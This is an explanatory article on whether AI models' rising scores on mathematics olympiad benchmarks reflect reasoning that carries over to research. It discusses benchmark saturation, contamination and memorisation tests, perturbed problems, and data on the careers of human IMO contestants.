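# Do AI gains on olympiad mathematics problems carry over to reasoning outside the benchmarks?

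## Olympiad benchmarks and the question of transfer

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which school students from around the world attempt six problems over two days. An olympiad problem needs only school-level mathematics, has a short solution that the organisers already know, and takes a gifted contestant minutes to hours. AI researchers have long used contest problems to measure how well language models reason, usually as a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with an agreed way of scoring. The largest models still made mistakes on grade-school word problems in 2021, but a model earned full marks at the IMO in July 2026.

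How much such a score matters depends on whether the improvement carries over to problems that nobody picked for a test, such as a lemma in an unfinished paper or a question in physics. Judging whether it does takes some knowledge of how the benchmarks work.

### How the contest benchmarks work

GSM8K is the easiest of the standard sets. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) released it in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, with about 8,500 word problems, 1,000 of them reserved for testing. In a typical problem, reprinted in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a girl sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the solver must find the total (72). Solutions take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. Contractors wrote the problems, other contractors solved them, and the set includes only problems for which the two answers matched.

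MATH, from the same year, is much harder. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) presents 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, sorted into seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. The model puts its answer in a marked box, and a program compares it with the stored answer after standardizing the notation, so that 0.5 and 1/2 count as the same.

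The hardest problems in MATH come from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which later became a separate benchmark. The AIME has two papers of 15 problems each year, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so scoring is simple and blind guessing almost never works. With only 30 problems a year, each one changes the score by 3.3 points. Sun, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the Boundaries of Reasoning*, put the standard error at about 2.6 times that of a 200-problem benchmark.

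Larger olympiad collections avoid the problem of small samples but have other problems. *OlympiadBench* (2024) contains mathematics and physics problems in English and Chinese, some with images, taken from official sources. Sun and colleagues count 2,133 problems in it, while Alshammari, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *MathNet*, count 6,142, presumably because they include different parts. It turned out to be only moderately difficult. Sun and colleagues cite a model with only 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that gets half of it right. *Omni-MATH* (2024) has 4,428 problems, many from a public web forum that may also be a source of training data. Many of the problems require proofs, so another language model has to grade the answers.

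A solution to a final-answer problem earns credit if its last number or expression matches a stored answer, while a proof earns credit only if the whole written argument is valid. Sun and colleagues give an example of each. The final-answer problem, on the left below, has the form of an AIME question, although its answer exceeds the AIME maximum of 999.

| | Final-answer problem | Proof problem |
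|---|---|---|
| Task | Find the remainder of the sum of the binomial coefficients C(2016·1234, 2016k), for k from 0 to 1234, modulo 2017². | A prime p divides 2ⁿ + 1 for some natural number n. Prove that p does not leave remainder 7 on division by 8. |
| Correct response | 1581330 | If n is even, 2ⁿ is a square that is congruent to −1 modulo p, so p is 2 or leaves remainder 1 on division by 4. If n is odd, 2ⁿ⁺¹ is a square congruent to −2, so p leaves remainder 1 or 3 on division by 8. |
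| Scoring | A program compares two numbers. | An expert, a language model or a proof checker goes through the argument. |

The problem on the left can be solved by guessing from small cases. If a small prime p replaces 2017 and a small number m replaces 1234, the remainder is p² − (m − 1)p + 2. For p = 3 and m = 2 it is 8, and for p = 5 and m = 2 it is 22. Anyone who spots the pattern in a handful of such cases can substitute the original numbers and get full marks without knowing why it holds. Sun and colleagues found models guessing answers on their benchmark without a rigorous derivation. The problem on the right leaves no answer to guess because it already states the conclusion.

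### One benchmark after another

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. On GSM8K, *TinyGSM* (2023) passed 80% in December 2023 with small models, starting from one with 1.3 billion parameters. The first models tested on MATH scored between 3.0% and 6.9%, but by 2025 *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) listed both benchmarks as largely saturated. The MathArena project runs models on new contests as soon as the problems appear. On the February 2025 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), models released before September 2024 scored under 10%; later that year OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 88% there and 95% on AIME 2025. By 2026 GPT-5.5 scored 97% on the new editions of both contests. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, retired them from their active suite, along with proof contests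 such as the USA Mathematical Olympiad, where the best score had risen from just under 5% to 98% in a year. At the 2025 IMO, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each earned 35 of 42 points. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reported that dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese social-media company RedNote, earned all 42 in July 2026, and ABC Color's *IA alcanza puntaje perfecto en Olimpiada Internacional de Matemáticas* (2026) lists a system from Huawei with the same result.

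Few people expected progress this fast. Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated from their 2021 results that a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters to solve 80% of GSM8K, and TinyGSM reached that score with less than a millionth as many. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that a score of 40% on MATH would take 10³⁵ parameters, which they called impractical, and concluded that progress would need new algorithms instead. Their conclusion about algorithms has held up well. Both extrapolations varied the size of the model but held the training method fixed, and the changes since then have been largely in the method.

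Some contest sets still leave models room to improve. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, solves 78.4% of the problems in the test that Alshammari and colleagues built from 47 countries' official olympiad booklets. But hard sets do not stay hard for long. In August 2025 the MathArena group built a set called Apex from 12 competition problems that four leading models had failed on all four attempts. Those models therefore scored zero on it, but the best score is now about 80%.

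### Four terms from training and testing

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a training method in which a model tries many solutions to a problem and is rewarded for each one that passes an automatic check. In contest mathematics, the check usually compares the model's final answer with the correct one. A reward that depends only on the final answer is called an outcome reward. Cobbe and colleagues noted in 2021 that some solutions reach the right answer by flawed reasoning.

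Pass@k is the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. It rises quickly with k. For example, a model that solves a problem in 5% of independent attempts has an 81% chance of solving it at least once in 32. Balunovic and colleagues report pass@1, averaged over four runs, which is closer to what a user gets by asking once.

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. A Lean benchmark provides the formal statement of a theorem with a placeholder for the proof, and the model has to replace it with code that the checker accepts.

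A harness is software around a model that calls it many times, splits the problem into parts and checks drafts. It can raise a model's score substantially. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), experts graded Gemini 2.5 Pro on 30 hard proof problems. The model earned 17.6% of the points alone and 24.8% inside a harness that other researchers had built for it.

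### What transfer means

Transfer is improvement on one kind of problem that brings improvement on another kind, which nobody used to train or select the model. One can measure it by running an earlier and a later model on two sets of problems, a source (the benchmark) and a target (the problems one cares about). If the gain in percentage points is G_s on the source and G_t on the target, the transfer ratio is G_t/G_s. A ratio of 1 looks like full transfer and a ratio of 0 like none.

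The ratio is informative only if difficulty, compute and contamination are comparable across the two sets. If the later model had a harness and 32 attempts on the benchmark but a single attempt on the target, G_s includes a boost from the harness and extra attempts that G_t lacks. Contamination, the presence of test problems or their solutions in a model's training data, raises the source score but not the target score.

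Suppose a model scores 50% on a contest benchmark and its successor scores 80%, while on a set of research problems the successor gains 5 points. The ratio of the gains is 5/30, or about 0.17. At least three explanations fit these two gains, so the ratio alone doesn't show that five-sixths of the progress was illusory.

In one of them, the successor has memorised some of the problems. Suppose the benchmark has 100 problems, and 25 of the 30 newly solved ones entered the training data between the two versions. Then only five reflect better reasoning, and the real gain is about as large on the source as on the target. Such memorisation is plausible. After using human results to adjust for each year's difficulty, Balunovic and colleagues found that many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on AIME 2024, which had long been available online, than their results on the new 2025 exam would predict.

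In another story the target is simply harder. Dekoninck and colleagues summarise their leaderboard with a formula from the theory of testing:

p = σ(α(θ − d)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here p is the chance that a model gets a question right, θ is the model's ability, d is the question's difficulty, and α measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If α is always 1, moving from 50% to 80% takes a rise in θ of about 1.39, which multiplies the odds of success by four on every question. If the earlier model solved 1.8% of a set of hard research problems, the same rise in θ would bring its successor to 6.8%, a gain of 5 points. The ratio of this gain to the 30-point gain is 0.17, even though the improvement in ability transferred completely.

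The third explanation is narrow skill, which is credible only once the other two have been ruled out. If the earlier model had started at 40% on the research problems, quadrupled odds would have taken its successor to about 73%, so a rise to only 45% would be a real shortfall. Because this comparison depends on the starting score, a transfer ratio reported without it is nearly useless. If the successor also keeps its 30-point lead on a contest written after its training ended, memorised answers cannot be the main explanation. Most likely, the model then got better at something peculiar to contests, such as recognising which of a few dozen standard tricks a problem calls for.

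The formula assumes that skill transfers, because it gives each model a single ability for all questions. It can predict the scores that full transfer would produce, but to find out whether transfer happened, a researcher has to look for scores that depart from those predictions. Such departures appear even between similar sets of contest problems. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025), OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini led on AIME, while DeepSeek R1 led on Omni-MATH.

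Saturation adds a further difficulty. Once the source score reaches 100%, G_s can only be zero, so the ratio is undefined just when people most want it. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of research-level proofs in theoretical computer science, lists both GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at 100% on AIME 2026, a figure taken from MathArena's site in September 2026. (Dekoninck and colleagues give 97% for GPT-5.5, a difference of about one problem in 30.) On the research proofs, GPT-5.5 scores 18.1% and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 4.5%, so models with perfect AIME scores can still differ fourfold on harder work. But the drop from 100% to 18.1% compares two score levels and does not measure gains. The metrics also differ, since the AIME score is the average accuracy of final answers, while the research score counts the proofs found over five runs, each with ten rounds of exchange between a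 prover and a verifier.

### Distances of transfer

A target can lie close to the contest benchmarks or a long way off. From near to far, the main distances are these:

1. New and altered contest problems. A perturbed problem is a benchmark problem with its numbers, wording or structure changed, to see whether a model's success survives. Luong and colleagues, for instance, rewrote an Austrian olympiad problem about three positive numbers by replacing them with combinations of the sides of a triangle.
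2. Full proofs. The problems can be the very same ones, but the model now has to produce a valid argument.
3. Research questions with known answers. Someone has recently published the result, so a stored answer exists, but the problem may take specialist knowledge and has no solution designed to fit into an exam.
4. Unpublished and open problems. For an unpublished problem, the answer exists only in the notes of a few people. For an open one there is no answer to compare with, and possibly no solution within reach of current methods.
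5. Work outside mathematics, where experts may disagree about what counts as a correct result.

These steps differ in kind as well as size. Moving from contest answers to contest proofs changes the scoring but can leave the problems the same. Moving from contest proofs to published research questions with stored answers changes the problems and usually brings back scoring by final answer. A model can therefore score higher on the research questions than on the contest proofs without being better at research than at contest mathematics. Moving to open problems also changes the selection, since the easy ones tend to have been solved already.

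## Why contest skill might or might not carry over to research

An IMO contestant knows before reading a problem that it has a short, school-level solution and that any statement they are asked to prove is true. A researcher usually starts with none of these assurances.

Contestants know that the statement they are asked to prove is true, which helps them more than it may seem. They have about 90 minutes per problem and can spend all of it looking for a proof. A researcher has months or years but must divide that time between looking for a proof and looking for a counterexample, and may discover that the question makes little sense as posed. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 78 counterexamples among the results on 372 open problems that OpenAI released in October 2026.

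Olympiad problems also need few definitions, while research depends on a literature that takes years to learn. Patterns that hold in the standard theory can fail beyond it. Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, gave an example from her field in her August 2025 Scientific American essay, *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*. Every model she asked assumed that idempotents (operations that have no further effect when repeated) behave the same way in weak infinite-dimensional categories as in ordinary ones, which experts know is false.

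Research involves forming concepts and hypotheses as well as solving problems, as the economists Agarwal and Gaule (2020) point out in *Invisible Geniuses*. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician Bessis (2026) recalls that his second-best theorem takes only a few pages of group theory to prove once the preliminaries are right, yet writing the paper drained him so much that he never submitted it. An exam could set that theorem as a problem only by supplying the preliminaries, and then most of the work would probably already be done.

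### The case for transfer

Contest and research problems both require long chains of valid steps, a search among possible strategies, and the ability to catch one's own mistakes. A general improvement in catching mistakes could have a modest effect on contest results and a much larger one on long research proofs. Suppose a solver gets each step right 98% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the argument. It would then get a 20-step contest proof right 67% of the time and a 500-step research proof right about once in 24,000 attempts. If it learned to catch and repair 95% of its mistakes, its error rate per step would fall from 2% to 0.1%, and its chance of success would rise to 98% on the contest proof and 61% on the research proof.

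The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that the solver already knows which 500 steps to attempt. In research, finding those steps is often the hard part. But research also includes many small contest-style problems, such as proving an inequality needed for a lemma, and a strong contestant can often solve those quickly.

People who train for contests seem to pick up general habits too. In *Lessons from math olympiads*, Evan Chen lists learning how to think and learning to work hard without giving up. A rough counterpart of persistence in a model is how long it can reason usefully. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, an interview about OpenAI's 2025 result, the hosts said this had grown from a tenth of a minute to around a hundred minutes in a year. They described the methods behind the gain as general-purpose and applicable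 far beyond competition mathematics. However, a hundred minutes is about the time a contestant has for one IMO problem, while research takes months.

### The case against

Contest organisers choose problems that can be solved with techniques a well-trained teenager knows. If a problem needs two of 60 known techniques, there are 1,770 pairs to try, far more than a student can test in 90 minutes but very few for a computer. Trying pairs doesn't help when a problem needs a technique outside those 60. A model could therefore become excellent at contests by learning the known techniques thoroughly, without learning anything about inventing new ones.

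How damaging this is depends on how much research can be done with existing methods. A model can draw on techniques from the whole published literature, and some open problems may have stayed open only because nobody had combined the right two techniques. In a September 2026 interview, *Daniel Litt* (Li and Litt, 2026), the University of Toronto mathematician says that today's models can combine known techniques and search enormous spaces. He counts an autonomous solution of the Erdős unit distance problem among the impressive results.

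Another objection is that a good score on a test is weak evidence of general ability if a specialised system can also do well on it. A commenter in the forum discussion *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* pointed out that AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind built specifically for mathematics, had already improved performance at the IMO.

Even a general system's medal can be uninformative. Before the 2025 contest, Greg Burnham argued in Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* that people should look for creative solutions, regardless of the medal's colour. Afterwards, in Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO*, he concluded that the five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve. The sixth was much harder than anything they had solved. Unluckily, the contest had almost no problems of intermediate difficulty,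 where an advance would have been visible.

A harder or better-balanced exam would fix Burnham's problem, but it would not answer the mathematician G. H. Hardy's argument that the only test of originality in mathematics is original work. *What advice would you give to young people starting out in math* reprints the passage in which Hardy argued this, which is about the Tripos, Cambridge's mathematics examination.

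### What became of the medallists

Among people, contest results predict success in research. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) mentions the correlation between IMO success and the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, in presenting the IMO as the leading benchmark for mathematical reasoning in language models.

The most detailed evidence for the correlation comes from Agarwal and Gaule. They searched databases of mathematics doctorates, publications and citations for all 4,710 people who competed at the IMO between 1981 and 2000. The publication and citation data ran to 2015. They estimated how each career outcome varied with the contestant's score out of 42, adjusting for country and year.

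| Outcome | Average for all contestants | Change with each extra IMO point |
|---|---|---|
| Doctorate in mathematics | 22% | +1.0 percentage point |
| Doctorate from a top-ten school | 7% | +0.5 percentage points |
| Publications in mathematics | 3.3 | +2.6% |
| Citations in mathematics | 34.6 | +4.3% |
| Invitation to speak at the International Congress of Mathematicians | 0.9% | +0.1 percentage points |
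| Fields Medal | about 0.2% | +0.03 percentage points |

These effects are large. A contestant who scored one standard deviation (11 points) above the mean was about 11 percentage points more likely than an average contestant to earn a doctorate. Each point on the two hardest problems of an exam was associated with a 1.3 percentage point higher chance of a doctorate, compared with 0.9 for each point on the other four, although the difference is less than two standard errors. Gold medallists who went on to a doctorate were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as other graduates of top-ten programmes, but this estimate is based on very few people, since fewer than ten of the 4,710 contestants won one.

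A later study also links contest success to research success. *Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2025) found that 3 in 100 IMO gold medallists go on to win a major science prize, 60 times the rate among MIT alumni.

Still, score, country and year together account for only about 15% of the variation in who gets a doctorate. Contestants from low-income countries also produced 34% fewer publications and received 56% fewer citations than contestants from rich countries with the same score. Agarwal and Gaule suggest several possible reasons, including weaker universities and the pull of better-paid careers.

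Winning a medal might itself help a contestant's career, in which case the correlation would be weak evidence of ability. To test this, Agarwal and Gaule compared contestants just above and just below the medal cutoffs. Those just above were 1.4 percentage points more likely to earn a doctorate, with a standard error of 2.5. This gives no sign that the medal mattered, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest effect. The score more likely measures something the contestant already has.

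That reading is exactly what makes the result hard to apply to models. Write a score as S = A + C, where A is general mathematical ability and C is skill peculiar to contests, and suppose the two vary independently. On average, each extra point of S then goes with

Var(A) / (Var(A) + Var(C))

extra points of A. If teenagers differ mostly in ability, with Var(A) = 9 and Var(C) = 1, a contestant who scores ten points more has nine points more ability on average. A developer who trains a model on huge numbers of contest problems may raise C a great deal and A only a little. If the variances among models are the other way round, the same ten points go with only one point of ability.

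Agarwal and Gaule consider whether contestants from poorer countries might train harder for the IMO, so that the same score would reflect less ability. They doubt it, because rich countries have better training camps and materials. The worry is much stronger for models, because a training run involves far more practice than any teenager could do. The forum essay *Recent AI model progress feels mostly like bullshit* uses intelligence tests to make the general point that a high score supports predictions about a person partly because the test is informative within the population that takes it.

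The correlation also concerns what medallists achieved after years of further study, whereas a model's score is supposed to measure what the model can do now. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London whom Riehl quotes, had an IMO gold medal when he arrived at Cambridge but was "in no position to help any of the research mathematicians there." But a model has already absorbed much of the material that Buzzard still had to learn, so the human record could understate a model's prospects as easily as overstate them.

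### The mathematicians' dispute

Mathematicians were arguing about how contests relate to research long before AI models attempted olympiad problems. In a 2016 blog post, Evan Chen agreed that olympiads are very different from research, but objected to people bringing this up after every olympiad success to belittle medallists. He compared it to telling a world-class table-tennis player that table tennis isn't tennis. Nobody thinks less of the player because the sports differ, and there is no reason to expect her to be world-class at both.

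This is a sensible defence of students, but it doesn't support citing a model's medal as a sign of research ability. If anything, Chen's comparison counts against doing so. He also wrote that both sides of the argument accepted that contests and research "are not so correlated", but Agarwal and Gaule's data later contradicted that view, at least for people.

Litt applied the distinction to AI in July 2025, shortly after OpenAI announced its gold-medal score. In a statement reprinted by Willison (2025), he called the result immensely impressive, but asked whether an AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon and answered, "Obviously not." He said the likely obstacles to autonomous research were long context, long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data, but that some or all of them might soon disappear.

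In an essay that August, Riehl pointed out that a frontier research problem may take nine years, while an olympiad paper takes nine hours. She also objected that models often generate many solutions and submit the best, which she compared to letting several students work separately and hand in only the strongest paper. Her objection is fair when comparing models with students, but it matters less for transfer, because a laboratory can also make many attempts at a research problem, provided it has some way to tell which attempt is right. Riehl wanted to insist on proofs that a program such as Lean can check, and she judged that AI could not quite produce them yet.

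Bradford (2026), an olympiad contestant and high-school student in New York, argues in *What Does AI Do for Olympiad Students?* that solving contest problems can be a meaningful capability even though they are designed for school-level techniques. Bradford had invented a problem and solved it in about forty minutes; GPT-6 found a much cleaner solution in about three. This is one anecdote, but the problem was new, and it shows that the skill is useful outside an exam.

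### Which predictions events have tested

Litt's answer about the Riemann hypothesis held for sixteen months. The hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how closely the count of prime numbers follows a simple formula, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge announced that Anthropic models had proved a generalised form of it in 17.4 million lines of Lean code, as Aaronson (2026) reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library have verified the proof.

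Litt's answer was wrong as a forecast, but his caution about inferring research ability from a medal is harder to judge. Developers changed a great deal in those sixteen months, and a better training method can improve both contest scores and research results without the first causing the second.

In March 2025 Litt had also bet Tamay Besiroglu, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, that by 2030 AI would not autonomously produce papers as good as the best of 2025 at a cost comparable to that of human experts. He gave Besiroglu three-to-one odds. By February 2026 he expected to lose, according to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026), and in August he conceded. He said in Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* that no model had yet met the standard, but he thought one would very soon.

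His explanation is that some of the capabilities models lacked in 2025 turned out to be easier to acquire than he had expected, while others were unnecessary because models far exceed people in some respects and can use those strengths to make up for missing human skills. If he is right, a list of what human researchers need is a poor guide to what a model needs, and several of the structural differences between contests and research may matter less for models than for people.

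Riehl's demand for checkable proofs has been partly met. Leech and colleagues report complete Lean certificates for 42% of OpenAI's 372 October results, but warn that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. In November Aaronson noted that several AI results without a Lean certificate had needed retraction, but none with one had. Riehl's contrast between nine hours and nine years also looks weaker now that the best model has solved six or seven of ten research problems in a June 2026 test (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*).

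Doubts about whether models can do the work that comes before a proof have held up better. Litt had assumed that a model able to write one paper for a top journal could write any of them. He now says this is definitely not true, because the models' best work covers only a small part of what mathematicians do. Li and Litt list theory building and identifying the right questions among the models' remaining weaknesses. Similarly, in Bradford's experience, models that solve almost any olympiad problem are still poor at writing good ones.

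## Tests on new and altered contest problems

If a model scores well on contests because it memorised the answers, its scores should fall on problems of the same kind whose answers it cannot have memorised. Researchers get such problems by waiting for new contests or by altering old problems. Both sorts are very close to the benchmark, so they are the easiest tests of transfer to pass, and a model that fails them badly is unlikely to do well on research.

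### Contests newer than the model

Mathematics contests recur, so MathArena can keep testing models on new problems. Balunovic and colleagues run models on each new contest within hours or at most a few days of its end, far too soon for a developer to train on the problems. The organisers have already vetted the problems for originality. The leaderboard flags the score of any model released after the contest. GPT-5's 95% on AIME 2025 is flagged because OpenAI released the model six months after the exam.

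The same project checked AIME 2024 for contamination by using human contestants' results to adjust for each year's difficulty. For example, if the top 5% of students solved at least 10 problems in 2025 and at least 11 in 2024, a model that solved 10 in 2025 should solve about 11 in 2024. Many models scored above their predicted 2024 scores by the 10 to 20 points mentioned earlier, and QwQ-Preview-32B, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), did so by about 40. The excess was much smaller on HMMT, probably because fewer training sets include that contest.

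Human results show how hard an exam was for people, and an exam with more long calculations might be harder for students but not for models. But that mismatch could arise on HMMT as easily as on AIME, so the smaller excess on HMMT favours contamination as the explanation. Chance is a bigger concern, because a model that scores 80% on 30 problems has a margin of error of about 14 points, or 7 if one treats its four attempts at each problem as independent, which they aren't. All the models were also tested on the same 60 AIME problems, so the fact that many of them did too well on the 2024 exam is weaker evidence than it seems, though chance is much less likely to explain QwQ's 40 points.

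Problems in new contests are not always new either. Balunovic and colleagues found 8 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems online in a similar form, compared with one from HMMT 2025. Most of these were easy, and the researchers judged that the overall results still held.

A lower score on a new exam does not prove contamination. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) reports that a model trained on data up to July 2024 solved 58.5% of the AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 but only 36.7% of those from 2025. Most of the difference arose because the model's reasoning reached a conclusion on 62.0% of the old problems but only 36.7% of the new ones. Whenever it reached a conclusion on a 2025 problem, the answer was right. The study therefore attributes the drop to harder problems. That is plausible, but a model might also reach a conclusion more easily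 on a problem it has partly memorized. The study does report a slight sign of memorization, since 6.6% of the unfinished attempts on the old problems still gave the right answer.

Better evidence comes from using contests held after a model's release to test it before and after further training. *Seirênes* (2026) reports such tests for small models trained on problem collections that include old contest problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Alibaba released in September 2024, improved from 5.3% to 17.8% on AIME 2026. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, from August 2025, improved from 31.9% to 39.4% on HMMT 2026. This is transfer in the strict sense, but only from old contests to new ones, and the AIME gain amounts to fewer than four problems out of 30.

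In 2024, a project called GSM1k ran a similar check on grade-school problems, using new questions written in the style of GSM8K. *EngiBench* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that scores fell by up to 8%. The drop is real but small, and it leaves most of the progress on GSM8K intact.

### Completing truncated problems

A more direct way to detect memorisation is to give a model the beginning of a benchmark problem and see whether it can supply the rest. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, did this with MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, and several other sets. One prompt was "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B completed the original question word for word, asking when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and then gave the correct answer, 7. Nothing in the prompt hints at 2²⁴. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B made up a different question about divisors.

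The table gives the percentage of problems that each model completed word for word from the first 60% of the text. Alibaba released the Qwen2.5 models in September 2024, before the two sets at the bottom appeared.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC (American Mathematics Competitions) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
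| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also answered 53.6% of MATH-500 problems correctly when shown only 60% of each problem, compared with 2.0% on LiveMathBench. Wu and colleagues think the model's memorisation of MATH-500 also explains why training with random rewards raised Qwen's scores on that benchmark.

The test can raise false alarms when little text is missing. Given 80% of each AIME 2025 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed five of the 30 word for word, although it cannot have seen the exam. Anand (2026) explains in *How Much Is Left Matters* that AIME problems tend to end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which is often all that remains to be completed. Across seven models, exact completion falsely flagged 8.6% of recent AIME problems when the models saw 80% of the text, but none when they saw 40% or 60%. The false alarms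 therefore do not undermine the figures in the table.

Anand also filtered out predictable endings by counting a near-verbatim completion only if models from other families did badly on the same problem. With 60% of the text shown, 11.4% of MATH-500 problems still counted for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, compared with at most 1.6% for any model from the three other families. The contamination of Qwen2.5 therefore appears to be real.

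A model can pass the word-for-word completion test even after learning from contaminated data, so passing is weak evidence that its training data were clean. DeepSeek built R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B further. The new model completes 2.6% of MATH-500 problems word for word, against 54.6% for the original. The further training may have removed the verbatim recall but not the advantage of having seen the problems, though Anand says the data do not prove this.

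Even a clear positive result doesn't show how much a score is inflated, because a model that can recite a problem might also have been able to solve it unaided. Measuring the inflation requires comparing results on old and new problems.

### Problems from less familiar contests

Another way to avoid memorised material is to use contests that few people discuss online. Khatibi, Radamovich and Brenner (2025), in *EEFSUVA*, collected 39 problems with numerical answers, mainly from regional and national olympiads in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union, with a few from books by the mathematician Vladimir Arnold. GPT-5 Thinking solved 14 of the 39 (35.89%), and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved none. Both models scored around 80% or 90% on MathArena's final-answer contests.

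Khatibi and colleagues suggest that the usual benchmarks overstate ability because they draw on a narrow range of contests. Their results fit that idea but do little to establish it. They looked for problems that need an unusual extra step, so the set may simply be harder than AIME. They also point out that the problems are at least five years old and freely available, so contamination should have raised the scores. With 39 problems, the margin of error on GPT-5's result is about 15 points either way.

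In one transcript from the paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro was working on a game with coins in boxes, and its analysis of small cases contradicted a formula that it attributed to the official IMO Shortlist. The model treated the conflict as a sign that its own analysis might be flawed. Khatibi and colleagues believe that it had recognised a similar problem and reused the structure of that problem's answer. If so, familiarity with contest problems can lower a model's score as well as raise it.

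Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.4% on MathNet's problems from 47 countries, which suggests that unfamiliar contests are less of an obstacle now. MathNet and EEFSUVA differ in difficulty, so this score doesn't measure improvement on EEFSUVA, but it is evidence against the idea that models can only handle the famous Western competitions.

### Templates

Altering old problems is easier than waiting for new ones, and it lets researchers compare results problem by problem. The simplest method is a symbolic template. For the GSM8K problem about the girl who sells clips, a template replaces her name with a variable and the 48 friends with an even number x, and computes the answer as x + x/2. With x = 86, the answer is 129. A program can fill in the template to generate any number of versions, all of which need the same two steps.

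*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes three benchmarks of this kind. GSM-Symbolic varies the names and numbers in GSM8K problems, Functional MATH varies the numbers in MATH problems, and Putnam-AXIOM does the same for problems from the Putnam, an American competition for undergraduates. The early models tested on Functional MATH, of which GPT-4 was the best, scored 58% to 80% lower than on the original problems, in relative terms. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) recounts that accuracy fell by up to 65% on a version of GSM-Symbolic with one extra clause that seems relevant but isn't.

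These numbers are now mostly of historical interest. Templates are also limited as a test, because a model that has learned the method for one version can apply it to every other. Balunovic and colleagues make this criticism of perturbed benchmarks in general. Testing whether a model knows when a method applies requires changing the problem so that the method no longer works.

### MATH-Perturb

Huang and colleagues altered 279 problems from the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, 164 from its training set and 115 from its test set. Twelve PhD students wrote two new versions of each problem, changing as few words as possible while making sure that the answer changed. The original method still works on the simple version but fails on the hard one, which needs a different and more difficult method. A second annotator checked every answer. The models were not allowed to run code, because a brute-force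 search trivially solves many of the problems.

One of the original problems is to find the probability that three people, chosen at random from ten around a table, sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people from ten and 10 blocks of three consecutive seats, so the answer is 10/120 = 1/12.

In the hard version, the three presenters are picked in a specific order, and the problem is to find the probability that the second sits next to both the first and the third. The second presenter must therefore sit between the other two. There are 10 choices for that person and 2 ways to assign the neighbours, so 20 of the 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 possible orders are favourable, which gives a probability of 1/36.

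In the solution that Huang and colleagues reprint, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly stated that all three people must sit consecutively, but then treated this condition as sufficient and answered 1/12, in effect solving the original problem instead of the altered one. Over 20 trials, the model got the altered problem right half the time, and 30% of its mistakes were of this kind.

Huang and colleagues tested 18 models. The table shows the percentage of problems solved by six of them.

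| Model | Original | Simple version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 58.8 | 51.6 | 27.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |

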